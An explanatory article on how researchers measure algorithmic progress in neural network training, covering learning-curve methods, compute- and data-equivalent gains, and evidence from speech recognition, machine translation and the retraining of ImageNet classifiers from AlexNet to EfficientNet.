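# Measuring algorithmic progress in neural network training: learning curves, data projections and the evidence from speech recognition and translation

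## What learning curves show and what counts as algorithmic progress

Neural networks have improved quickly since about 2012, as developers trained them with more computing power ("compute"), more data and better methods. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in training methods or network designs that gives better results from the same compute and data, or the same results from less. Researchers can count operations and training examples if they have the records, but they have to infer the quality of a method from its results, usually by comparing the learning curves of an older method and a newer one.

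A list of record scores is a poor measure of algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that papers report performance in units that can't be compared with one another, and that most papers don't separate the method's contribution from that of extra compute. Even within one unit, gains of the same size can differ in significance. A five-point gain in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%.

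### How training works and what it costs

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts from random values. The network processes a small batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. The training program then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, and a rule called the optimizer moves all the parameters a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and most training recipes lower it towards the end of the run. Large runs repeat this cycle many thousands of times. Developers test the network on examples held back from training, because it can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting.

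Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly the additions and multiplications, in the whole run. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Hernandez and Brown calculate the one from the other:

training compute = FLOP per example × examples per epoch × number of epochs

Wall-clock time is the real time the run takes. It depends on the FLOP count, but also on the chips, how busy the software keeps them and how well the work splits across machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Flash Attention, a technique that cuts time and energy without changing the number of operations. It doesn't count as progress when measured in FLOP, even though it saves money for a developer who rents chips by the hour. Cost in dollars is a broader measure because it also changes with hardware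 and cloud infrastructure, as OpenAI notes in its summary of Hernandez and Brown's work.

### Training curves and data curves

A learning curve is any plot of a model's performance against what went into training. The term covers two rather different kinds of plot.

A training curve plots the performance of a single run against compute, steps or epochs. A data curve plots performance against training set size, and each point is a separate model trained to the end on that much data. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) use "learning curve" only for the data curve and warn that much of the neural network literature uses it for the training curve. A reader who confuses the two will mistake how quickly one model improves during training for the improvement that more data brings.

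Training curves are easy to get, because every run produces one. But the loss halfway through a run is not the final loss of a run half as long, because the learning rate has not yet come down. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on language models and found that loss curves could cross several times while the learning rate fell, so an optimizer that led mid-run could finish behind. They recommend comparing only final models. Taken strictly, that advice rules out estimating a speedup from the middle of a published training curve, which is often the only evidence an outsider has.

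A data curve costs more. Each point is a new run, and Viering and Loog point out that the best settings can depend strongly on the size of the training set, so that someone who tunes once and then keeps the settings fixed will draw too pessimistic a curve. In return the shape is often simple enough to extrapolate. A common fit is a power law with a floor:

error = a · n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training examples, c is the error that no amount of data would remove, and b is the scaling exponent, which determines how fast the error falls. If c is zero or is subtracted from the error, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes with slope b.

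Viering and Loog describe work by Hestness and colleagues, who found power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, with values of the exponent b between 0.07 and 0.35. The subject area mostly determined b, while network design and optimizer mainly changed the constant a. If that held everywhere, a better method would shift the line without changing its slope, and measuring progress would be fairly easy. Viering and Loog caution that most of the studies supporting power laws did not test rival formulas or report how well the curve fit, and they consider the power law only a good candidate.

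### Comparing an old method with a new one

The most direct comparison gives both methods the same compute, measured in FLOP, and compares their performance. It ignores how much data each method used and how long the runs took. The result is a difference in error or accuracy, and the significance of a given drop in error depends on the slope of the curve.

Many papers plot accuracy against epochs, but comparing networks at equal epochs can mislead because one epoch may take more compute in a larger network. In Hernandez and Brown's retraining, the 2014 image classifier GoogLeNet matched the 2012 classifier AlexNet in about one eleventh of the epochs. Each of those epochs took about 2.6 times as many operations, so the compute needed fell only 4.3-fold. Comparing at equal epochs can also understate progress, because it ignores any reduction in compute per epoch.

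Comparing methods at equal epochs isolates how much each one learns from a given number of passes through the data. The number of epochs still has to be chosen carefully. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss on new text fell at first, then rose as the models overfitted. A comparison at, say, 30 epochs could measure one method at its best and another well after it has started to overfit.

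The third approach fixes a target level of performance and measures how much compute each method needs to reach it. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) describe one method as two times better than another if it reaches the same threshold with half the compute. The result is a ratio, so progress in translation can be compared with progress in image recognition. However, the ratio doesn't count any performance a new method achieves above the target, and it can't measure a capability that no older method reached.

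Measured progress depends heavily on the performance target. It looks small if the old method could have reached the target with longer training, and large if the old method might have needed an enormous amount of compute or might never have reached it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice of target alone could change the rate of progress Hernandez and Brown report by around a factor of ten.

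### One gain in compute, two gains in error

Suppose that error falls as compute to the power −b, with no floor, and that a new method needs a quarter of the compute of the old one at every level of error. Running the new method at compute C is then as good as running the old one at 4C, so at equal compute

new error / old error = 4^(−b)

The new method's error is 13% lower when b = 0.1 (this ratio is 0.87) and 34% lower when b = 0.3 (the ratio is 0.66), although the method reduces compute fourfold in both cases.

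The calculation also works in reverse, which is useful because papers usually report the error but not the equivalent change in compute. If a new method cuts error by 10% at equal compute, the old method would need (1/0.9)^(1/b) times as much compute to match it. That is 2.9 times as much if b = 0.1 and 1.4 times as much if b = 0.3. A smaller reduction in error may therefore be the larger algorithmic gain if it comes from a field with a flatter learning curve, so comparing gains across fields requires an estimate of b.

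An irreducible error floor makes the drop in total error even smaller. If half of the old method's error is irreducible, the fourfold gain with b = 0.3 lowers the total error by only 17%, since it reduces only the other half. This is one reason why progress on an old benchmark can seem to stop while methods keep getting more efficient.

### Gains as multiples of compute and data

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to rise for the old method to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, worked the definition out for techniques that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and it carries over to training methods without trouble. Measure the old method's performance at compute C. Measure the new method's performance at the same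 C. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would reach the new performance. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Each model should be configured to make the best use of its budget, for instance in the balance between network size and amount of data. Otherwise the ratio partly measures poor configuration of the old method.

The same quantity is also called a "compute multiplier", a term that *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) applies to a method for choosing better training text. This method is a borderline case of algorithmic progress because it reduces the compute needed for a given accuracy without changing the network or the optimizer.

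The data-equivalent gain is the counterpart for data. If the new method reaches some loss with D examples, and the old one would need D′ examples to reach it, then

data-equivalent gain = D′ / D

In practice, D′ usually comes from a fitted curve. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, Wen and colleagues fitted the loss of the standard optimizer, AdamW, as α · D^(−B) + β for each network size. They then set this expression equal to a rival optimizer's loss L and solved for the data AdamW would have needed to reach it, which gives D′ = (α / (L − β))^(1/B). *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses much the same procedure. It converts each method's loss into the amount of data a fixed reference method would need, and reports ratios of those amounts.

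Gains in data and gains in compute are equal only when the two methods being compared use networks of the same size and spend the same compute on each example. They differ for the best recipe from Kim and colleagues, which uses much stronger measures against overfitting and averages many separately trained models. Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. That estimate assumes unlimited compute, but at an ordinary budget their recipe would probably have a compute-equivalent gain below one.

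Doubling time turns a gain into a rate. If efficiency rises by a total factor G over a period T, then

doubling time = T · ln 2 / ln G

An eightfold gain over three years is three doublings, or one a year. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which they describe as efficiency doubling every 16 months. A doubling time calculated this way assumes steady growth and uses only the two end points, so it is unreliable over short periods. For example, a fourfold gain between two papers gives a doubling time of six months if they appeared one year apart, and two years if they appeared four years apart.

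### When the lines cross

Two training methods can be compared by plotting error against compute, with both on logarithmic scales. If the old method's curve is a straight line sloping down to the right and the new method's is a parallel line to its left, the horizontal distance between them is the same at every error level. That distance is the compute-equivalent gain, and because it is constant, it can be given as a single number.

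Now make the new line steeper. Say the old method has b = 0.2, the new one has b = 0.3, and the lines cross at some amount of compute; call that amount 1. Someone with a budget of 1 sees no difference between the methods. What the old method does with a budget of 1,000, the new one does with 100, a tenfold gain. At a budget of 1,000,000 the gain is a hundredfold. To the left of the crossing the new method is worse: it needs ten times the compute to match what the old one does with a thousandth of a unit. In general, for a budget C on the old method and a crossing at C₀,

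gain = (C / C₀)^(1 − b_old / b_new)

A researcher who tested both methods only on small budgets would reject the better one.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C / f(C) matches the old method with compute C. This differs slightly from the ratio that Davidson and colleagues use, which starts from the new method's budget. The two definitions agree when the lines are parallel. In the example just given, a budget of 1,000 yields a gain of 10 on the first definition and about 32 on the second, because the second measures how much compute the old method would need to match the better result that the new method reaches with the full 1,000. A published gain therefore means little without its budget or target level. The gain has no finite value if the old method levels off above the target.

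Learning curves cross often enough to complicate comparisons. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees in which the data curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression, the simpler technique, ahead on small samples. Training curves of neural networks also cross. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) shows a pair that intersect several times even after the early part of training, and concludes that comparing such curves directly is ill-posed without a fixed target.

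### Why forecasters want the number

Forecasters of AI use algorithmic progress as one factor in a product:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × compute-equivalent gain

OpenAI likens this to adjusting for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar buys different amounts in different years. Growth in compute and algorithmic gains multiply because a developer can run more operations and also get more out of each one. Hernandez and Brown multiplied an estimated 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold algorithmic gain over the same years, for a combined increase of 7.5 million times. They describe this calculation as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

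Small differences in the estimated yearly rate of algorithmic progress compound quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train, and a threefold efficiency gain each year multiplies that by about 80, for a total increase of about 800,000 times. If efficiency only doubled each year, the multiplier would be 16 and the total 160,000. Over ten years, the cumulative gains at those two rates would differ by a factor of nearly sixty.

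The split between the factors also matters because they can slow down for different reasons. Spending depends on budgets, and hardware depends on chip-making. Data may become the tighter limit. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that compute for training language models grows fourfold a year while the stock of web text grows by about 3%. In that situation, a data-equivalent gain is worth more than a saving in FLOP. Multiplying the factors assumes that the learning curves are parallel lines, so that the algorithmic gain is the same at any amount of compute. If the gain instead depends on the amount of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues find for one major change of network design, a slowdown in spending would also reduce the algorithmic factor.

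### The measures and designs used in speech and translation

In speech recognition the standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the system's transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong, missing and added words:

WER = (wrong + missing + added) / words spoken

If a transcript of a ten-word sentence gets one word wrong and omits another, its WER is 20%. Lower is better, and WER can exceed 100% if the transcript adds enough extra words. A fall from 10% to 8% is a drop of two percentage points, or a relative reduction of 20%. The power-law arithmetic above applies to the relative reduction.

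Translation has no single correct answer. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with one or more human reference translations. It takes the share of the system's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in a reference, combines the four shares in a geometric mean, and lowers the score if the output is too short. The usual scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A good translation worded differently from the references scores well below 100, so the distance to 100 is not an error rate like WER. Scores on different test sets or language pairs aren't comparable.

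Two network designs dominate the history of speech recognition and translation. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for both before 2017, is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Small learned "gates" control what enters the memory, what stays and what passes on to the output. Training an LSTM leaves much of a modern chip's capacity for parallel work unused, because step 50 can't start until step 49 is finished.

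The Transformer, introduced in 2017, drops the step-by-step memory. Its central operation, attention, computes how much weight each position in a sequence should give every other position, and combines their information using those weights. During training it processes all positions in parallel, mostly through large matrix multiplications, which suit the hardware. But the number of operations in attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so the Transformer does not always save operations. Its advantage over an LSTM in wall-clock time can be quite different from its advantage in FLOP.

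## Expert judgement and accuracy records in speech recognition and translation

Before researchers retrained old networks under controlled conditions, they estimated algorithmic progress from experts' impressions and published records. Grace (2013) gathered both in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She covered logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms would account for a third to a half of the total gain.

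Grace usually subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from the overall improvement. Chess programs gained about fifty points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and hardware seemed to explain about half of that, though the estimates were very noisy. The evidence for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimization problem, was cleaner because it came from running the algorithms on modern hardware, and it showed that speed roughly doubled each year. But Grace warns that this field may not be typical, because it came to attention for its fast improvement.

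For machine learning, Grace had accuracy scores but no such split between hardware and algorithms. In many areas, the gains in percentage accuracy were diminishing steeply. In parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, reported accuracy rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, and then only to 93.2% by 2008. Grace points out that a slowdown on one scale can be an acceleration on another, and that an extra percentage point of accuracy arguably makes more difference to the usefulness of translation software near 90% than near 30%. But progress in parsing also slowed when measured by error rate, which fell by more than half in the first three years and by about a third in the next sixteen. The scores come from different tests, so this comparison is loose.

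The 50–100% figure therefore has little bearing on neural networks. AI Impacts, in *Trends in algorithmic progress*, repeats it "with low confidence" and adds that by 2017 observers had generally seen faster progress in machine learning.

### Two judgements that progress was levelling off

Grace also collected opinions. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, thought that software for most vision and language tasks reaches a plateau well below human ability and then improves extremely slowly. In an email that Grace reprints, he says that a field starts with a fairly high baseline from an almost trivial rule. For example, matching a pronoun to the most recent possible noun is right about 75–80% of the time. Moderate work on obvious improvements then brings a notable gain, and huge datasets, statistics and heavy tuning add somewhat more. After that, researchers can only push harder on the same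 methods, for steadily smaller gains.

Davis's example from translation was a system that scored 37 BLEU where its competitor had 35. That didn't impress him, but a specialist colleague told him that two points were really hard to get. In information extraction, the task of pulling facts out of news stories, a student's 1979 program reached about 40% accuracy, and systems some 35 years later were in the mid-60s. Davis said that those two numbers were not comparable and that he didn't systematically keep track of figures. He also allowed for exceptions, such as a recent triumph in image recognition by Geoffrey Hinton's group.

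Roger Moore, who had investigated progress in speech transcription, made a more definite claim in 2012. He thought error rates for conversational speech were approaching an asymptote of 20–50%. Later results can refute a number like that, which makes it more useful than Davis's impression. (Moore had also extrapolated how much more recorded speech perfect transcription would need.)

Experts could disagree about the cause of a gain even when they agreed on its size. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, told one of Grace's collaborators that Hinton's group had stunned the vision field with 15% error when everyone else got 25%, but he attributed the result to a well-established method, a very efficient implementation on graphics processors (GPUs), a large dataset and eight months of trying tricks. Only some of the tricks would count as algorithmic progress measured in FLOP, and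 the error rates don't show how much of the ten-point difference came from them.

### The 2015 conversation with Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt

In March and April 2015 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed three machine-learning researchers: Chris Olah, who had worked at Google; Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) is useful as evidence because it describes the state of speech recognition at the time and what the participants thought was wrong with published comparisons. It contains no method for measuring algorithmic progress and no learning curves.

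Amodei put the state of the art at about 30% word error rate in noisy surroundings and 6–7% in clean ones. He thought that error rates about four times lower might bring speech recognition into much wider use. His possible routes to lower error included:

- more data, whether fully labelled or not, and artificial noise added to clean recordings
- larger networks, split across many GPUs
- small changes of design, such as the number of layers, the loss function or the order of the training examples
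- wholesale changes of design.

Amodei gave a short history of the wholesale changes. Until about 2012, most systems used one statistical model to identify each speech sound and another, a hidden Markov model, to predict which sound would follow. Neural networks replaced the first model in 2012–2013, and Baidu and DeepMind then moved towards replacing the second with recurrent networks. Amodei didn't estimate how much each route had contributed. His list includes data and hardware as well as algorithms, so a falling error rate could come from any of them.

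Steinhardt complained that researchers expect every paper to include an experiment in which the new algorithm beats an older one. He often found these experiments uninformative, partly because people compute performance metrics in very different ways. Olah added that deep learning papers often omit training details that matter for replication. Without them, an outsider can't redraw an old method's learning curve, which makes progress much harder to measure.

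The notes give a general account of recent progress without naming a speaker, and it resembles LeCun's. Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old, and the change was that researchers made them much larger and ran them on many GPUs. Translation comes up only in passing.

### Speech recognition records from Deep Speech onwards

Most of the records in conversational speech use Hub5'00, a test set from a 2000 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST. Its Switchboard part contains phone calls between strangers on an assigned topic, while its CallHome part contains unscripted calls between friends and family members, which are harder for machines to transcribe. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a plateau of around 15% word error rate on Switchboard in the mid-2000s.

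Shortly before the Open Philanthropy conversation, Hannun, Case and colleagues at Baidu trained a recurrent network to turn audio directly into letters, without the usual pronunciation dictionary (*Deep Speech*, 2014). Its error rate on the full test set was 16.0%, compared with 18.4% for the best earlier result, a relative reduction of 13%.

The record system was trained on 2,300 hours of calls. When Hannun and colleagues trained on only the 300 hours that many other researchers used, the error was 25.9%, much worse than the old record and no better than an older system without neural networks. More data was clearly essential to the record, but it wasn't the whole explanation, because a rival neural system trained on 2,000 hours had only reached 19.9%. The drop from 25.9% to 16.0% also doesn't measure the effect of data alone, because the 300-hour result came from a single network, while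 the record system averaged four slightly larger ones.

Hannun and colleagues also built their own test of speech in noisy everyday settings, such as a cafeteria or a car in the rain. Their system got 19.1% of the words wrong, while Google's service, the best of four commercial rivals, got 30.5% wrong. On clean recordings both got about 6.6% wrong. Google's two results match the figures Amodei gave a few months later, so his "state of the art" was probably the best commercial service rather than Baidu's system.

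One experiment in the paper isolates the effect of adding noise to the training data. Two networks trained on the same 5,000 hours of speech, but one also trained on versions of it with added noise. That network had an error rate of 22.6% on noisy recordings, compared with 28.7% for the other, and the two were nearly equal on clean recordings.

### The claims of human parity

Two years later Microsoft announced that its system transcribed conversational speech as accurately as people. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, had found that the usual figure for human error, 4%, came from a "personal communication" of obscure origin. To replace it, they added the test set to a commercial transcription firm's weekly batch without telling the transcribers. The system made very slightly fewer errors than the professionals on both parts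 of the test.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) checked the human figure for IBM in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They had three experienced transcribers listen to the recordings several times and a fourth correct the results. On CallHome, the best transcript had an error rate of 6.8%, compared with 11.3% for Microsoft's human transcript. By this standard neither company had reached parity, and on CallHome parity looked like "a distant dream". Microsoft's next system equalled IBM's human score on the Switchboard part, though by then Xiong and colleagues accepted that human error varies with the effort people put in.

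IBM set the later records with *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model* (Tüske, Saon and colleagues, 2020) and *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021).

| Year | Transcript | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% | Xiong and colleagues |
| 2016 | Microsoft system | 5.8% | 11.0% | Xiong and colleagues |
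| 2017 | IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% | Saon and colleagues |
| 2017 | IBM system | 5.5% | 10.3% | Saon and colleagues |
| 2017 | Microsoft system | 5.1% | – | Xiong and colleagues |
| 2020 | IBM system | 4.7% | 7.8% | Tüske and colleagues |
| 2021 | IBM system | 4.3% | 6.8% | Tüske and colleagues |

The distant dream of matching people on CallHome took four years to achieve. The comparison with people is less convincing on the Switchboard part. Saon and colleagues had pointed out that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training data, which lets a network learn their voices. In 2021 Tüske and colleagues repeated that warning about their own record and added that they had tuned some settings on the test set. They concluded that they had practically reached the limit of the benchmark.

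Part of that limit came from errors in the reference transcripts. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, rescored the output of IBM's 2021 system. With the standard reference files, they got a word error rate of 4.63%, compared with the published 4.3%. A linguist then corrected the reference transcripts. Most of the errors came from a script that had turned every contraction into two words, so that "I'm" became "I am" whatever the speaker had said. With the corrections and some more lenient scoring rules, such as not penalizing a missing "uh-huh", the same output had an error rate of 2.30%.

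Faria and colleagues scored commercial services the same way in early 2022. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had error rates of 6.4%, 5.0% and 4.5%, and an older IBM model had 9.7%. Two human transcription services that labelled the speakers had error rates of 4.8% and 4.3%, but charged more than a dollar a minute, compared with a few cents for the software. By this measure, some commercial software transcribed clear telephone English about as accurately as paid transcribers. These results don't describe the best systems of 2026.

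### Translation and its human judges

In translation the change of method was more abrupt. Until the mid-2010s the leading systems were phrase-based, meaning they assembled translations from short word sequences using statistics from existing translations. Klubička and Toral (2017), in *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation*, report that developers entered neural systems in nine language directions at the 2016 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Human judges rated the neural systems significantly better than the phrase-based ones in eight directions. In the ninth, a phrase-based system scored higher, but not significantly. Klubička and Toral then had annotators mark the errors in the output of three systems. The neural system made 54% fewer errors than the worst phrase-based one.

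Google claimed in 2016 that its neural system was closing the gap with human translators. Because BLEU doesn't fully capture translation quality, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) also reports ratings by people fluent in both languages, who compared translations side by side and scored each from 0 to 6. A 2 meant that the translation kept some of the meaning but missed significant parts, a 4 that it kept most of the meaning with perhaps some grammar mistakes, and a 6 that it was perfect. These ratings are easier to interpret than a BLEU score, but raters can't record any improvement once they consider a translation perfect.

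Microsoft went further and claimed parity with human translation because people's scores for machine and human translations did not differ significantly. That is a weak standard, because a small or careless evaluation can miss a real difference. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) raises more specific doubts about the original language of the source texts, the evaluators' competence in translation, and how much surrounding text they could see. Surrounding text matters because a sentence can look fine alone but clash with the one before it.

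Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, addressed two of those doubts by asking professional translators to mark errors with the whole document in view. They evaluated the top WMT 2020 systems in two language pairs. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, and they ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers WMT had used. Some automatic metrics did better than the crowd workers. A series of human ratings is therefore no more reliable than a series of BLEU scores if the raters change over time. As with speech, these results describe older systems, and translation software has changed a great deal since 2020.

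### Why these records can't isolate algorithms

The quality gains were real and large, but almost everything changed at once, and the published record is a single error rate that combines the effects. Microsoft's 2016 paper gives an unusually detailed account of the changes. Training one network design on 2,000 hours of speech instead of 300 lowered its error from 7.7% to 6.6% on Switchboard and from 17.0% to 12.5% on CallHome. The 6.6% also depended on neural language models, which judge how plausible a sequence of words is. Without them, the same network's error was 8.6%. Combining this network with many others lowered the Switchboard error to the final 5.8%, but required training and running all of them. Microsoft's software for spreading the work over several servers also cut training times from months to between one and three weeks.

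The data comparison also shows that an improvement in error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly error falls as training data grows. If error follows a power law with no floor, the two CallHome results imply a scaling exponent of about 0.16, and the two Switchboard results imply one of about 0.08. A new method that removed 10% of the errors would then have the same effect as 1.9 times as much training data on CallHome and 3.7 times as much on Switchboard. Each exponent is a crude estimate from two points, but both come from the same network on two parts of one test set.

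Errors in the reference transcripts distort the conversion further. IBM's published error rate on Switchboard fell from 4.7% in 2020 to 4.3% in 2021, a relative reduction of 9%. Rescoring to account for transcript errors lowered the 2021 figure by two percentage points. If it would have lowered the 2020 figure by the same amount, the relative reduction was 15%. There is even less basis for converting BLEU scores, because BLEU isn't an error rate.

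The results from systems trained on 300 hours of recorded speech are the closest these records come to a controlled comparison. On CallHome, Deep Speech had a word error rate of 31.8% in 2014, Microsoft's single network 17.0% in 2016 and IBM's best single network 11.2% in 2021. Tüske and colleagues also report that, by combining several networks, they could match results that others had obtained from 2,000 hours only a few years before. Taken at face value, that is a nearly sevenfold data-equivalent gain. This is good evidence that methods improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain because nobody held compute fixed, IBM's language models had learned from the text of the larger collection, and Microsoft had designed its network for 2,000 hours, not 300.

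Some of that gain also depends on scale. A newer optimizer, AdamW, reduced errors by 7% in IBM's 300-hour system before a language model was added, but did not consistently improve the large models trained on 2,000 hours. In 2020 Tüske and colleagues had already concluded, after much work on methods for small datasets, that "nothing is more useful than more data".

### The plateau forecasts in hindsight

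Moore's floor of 20–50% was wrong, at least for telephone conversations in English. The comparison table in *Deep Speech* includes a 2011 system with an error rate of 16.1% on Switchboard, the easier half of the test, which was already below his range before he gave it. On CallHome, the harder half, Deep Speech got just under 20% in 2014, and IBM got 6.8% in 2021, about a third of his lower bound. Overfitting to a famous test can't explain a miss of that size, because IBM's 2021 systems also scored 6.3% and 5.2% on two other test sets, from 2002 and 2004, which Saon and colleagues had brought back in 2017 because nobody had used them for more than a decade.

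Davis's forecast is harder to score. His account of shrinking returns fits phrase-based translation well, and he said he was describing what researchers could do with the methods of the time. But the next large gain came from replacing those methods, and it cut errors by more than half, which is too much to count as slow improvement. In his favour, he expected quality to settle below human level, and professional translators still saw a clear gap between the best systems of 2020 and human translation.

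Both men had seen one family of methods stop improving and mistook that for the limit of the task. The participants in the 2015 conversation did better. Their notes list translation and voice recognition among the areas where particularly interesting progress might come within about five years, although nobody quantified that progress.

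## Retraining image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 under one protocol

Published error records reflect the combined effects of better methods, more data and more compute. Retraining the old networks on the same data, with nearly the same settings, helps isolate the effect of better methods. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, did this for image classification using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million images for training. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere in it.

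"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports how much training compute each later design needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The results cover only image classification from 2012 to 2019.

### How the measurement worked

Hernandez and Brown first trained AlexNet for 90 epochs. The correct label was then among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images, a measure called top-5 accuracy. (The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, but papers differ in how they present test images to the network.) Hernandez and Brown then trained the later networks and noted the first epoch at which each one matched AlexNet's 79.1%. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the epochs needed by the images per epoch and the FLOP per image.

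AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations to classify an image. Training on an image takes about three times as many, because it also involves computing how to adjust the parameters. Over 90 epochs of 1.28 million images, that comes to about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. EfficientNet-B0, a network from 2019, takes 0.39 billion operations per image and reached the target in 4 epochs, so it needed about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, a factor of 44 less than AlexNet.

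The settings and most of the code came from PyTorch, a widely used software library. The networks trained with the same optimizer, on batches of 256 images. The learning rate started at 0.01 for designs that predate batch normalization and at 0.1 for later ones. As a check, Hernandez and Brown tried three starting rates and three amounts of decay on one network, and PyTorch's suggested values did best.

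EfficientNet-B0, the network behind the headline figure, is an exception to the common protocol because Hernandez and Brown did not retrain it. Its developers supplied points from their own training curves and shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, from five epochs to one. The trend doesn't depend on this network. The best result up to 2018, from ShuffleNet v2, was a 25-fold gain over six years, which is a doubling time of between 15 and 16 months.

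### A 44-fold gain, split into epochs and cost per epoch

Hernandez and Brown estimated a doubling time of 16 months for the whole period. OpenAI takes Moore's law to mean that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, which would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over those seven years. The table lists ten of the sixteen networks Hernandez and Brown compared.

| Network | Year | Epochs to reach 79.1% | Billion FLOP per image | Training compute (10^15 FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
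|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 368 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 119 | 2.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 2016 | 7 | 11.46 | 308 | 0.9 |
| SqueezeNet | 2016 | 53 | 0.36 | 73 | 3.6 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
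| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44 |

Each gain is the product of two factors, the reduction in epochs and the reduction in FLOP per epoch. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each epoch took more compute (a factor of 0.38), so its gain was 4.3-fold. EfficientNet-B0 needed 22 times fewer epochs and 2.0 times less compute in each, for a 44-fold gain. ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain came slightly more from the reduction in compute per epoch (5.5) than from the reduction in epochs (4.5).

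These networks rank very differently by epochs than by compute. Wide ResNet-50 needed 7 epochs to reach AlexNet's accuracy, about a thirteenth as many as AlexNet and fewer than any other network in the table except EfficientNet-B0. But it takes 15 times as many operations per image, so it needed 16% more compute than AlexNet. ShuffleNet v2 looks mediocre by epochs, at 20, but it needed less than a twenty-eighth of Wide ResNet-50's compute. Hernandez and Brown call the saving in epochs "data efficiency", which is a little misleading because all the networks learned from the same 1.28 million images. The saving is in passes through the data and isn't a data-equivalent gain.

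The table also shows that progress on this measure was uneven. GoogLeNet held the record from 2014 until MobileNet arrived in 2017. ResNet-50, which came between them and whose design became very influential, needed nearly twice GoogLeNet's compute to reach 79.1%. It finished at 92.8%, against 88.0% for GoogLeNet, but the measure doesn't reflect this advantage because it counts only the compute needed to reach the lower target.

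### Training curves plotted against compute

Hernandez and Brown also plotted accuracy against the FLOP spent so far, which shows the whole training curve instead of one point on it. On this plot ResNet-50 is above VGG-11 at every budget, and GoogLeNet is above AlexNet. They describe this as one network dominating another. The dominant network needs less compute to reach any accuracy the other can reach, so the choice of target accuracy can't reverse the ranking, though it can change the size of the gain.

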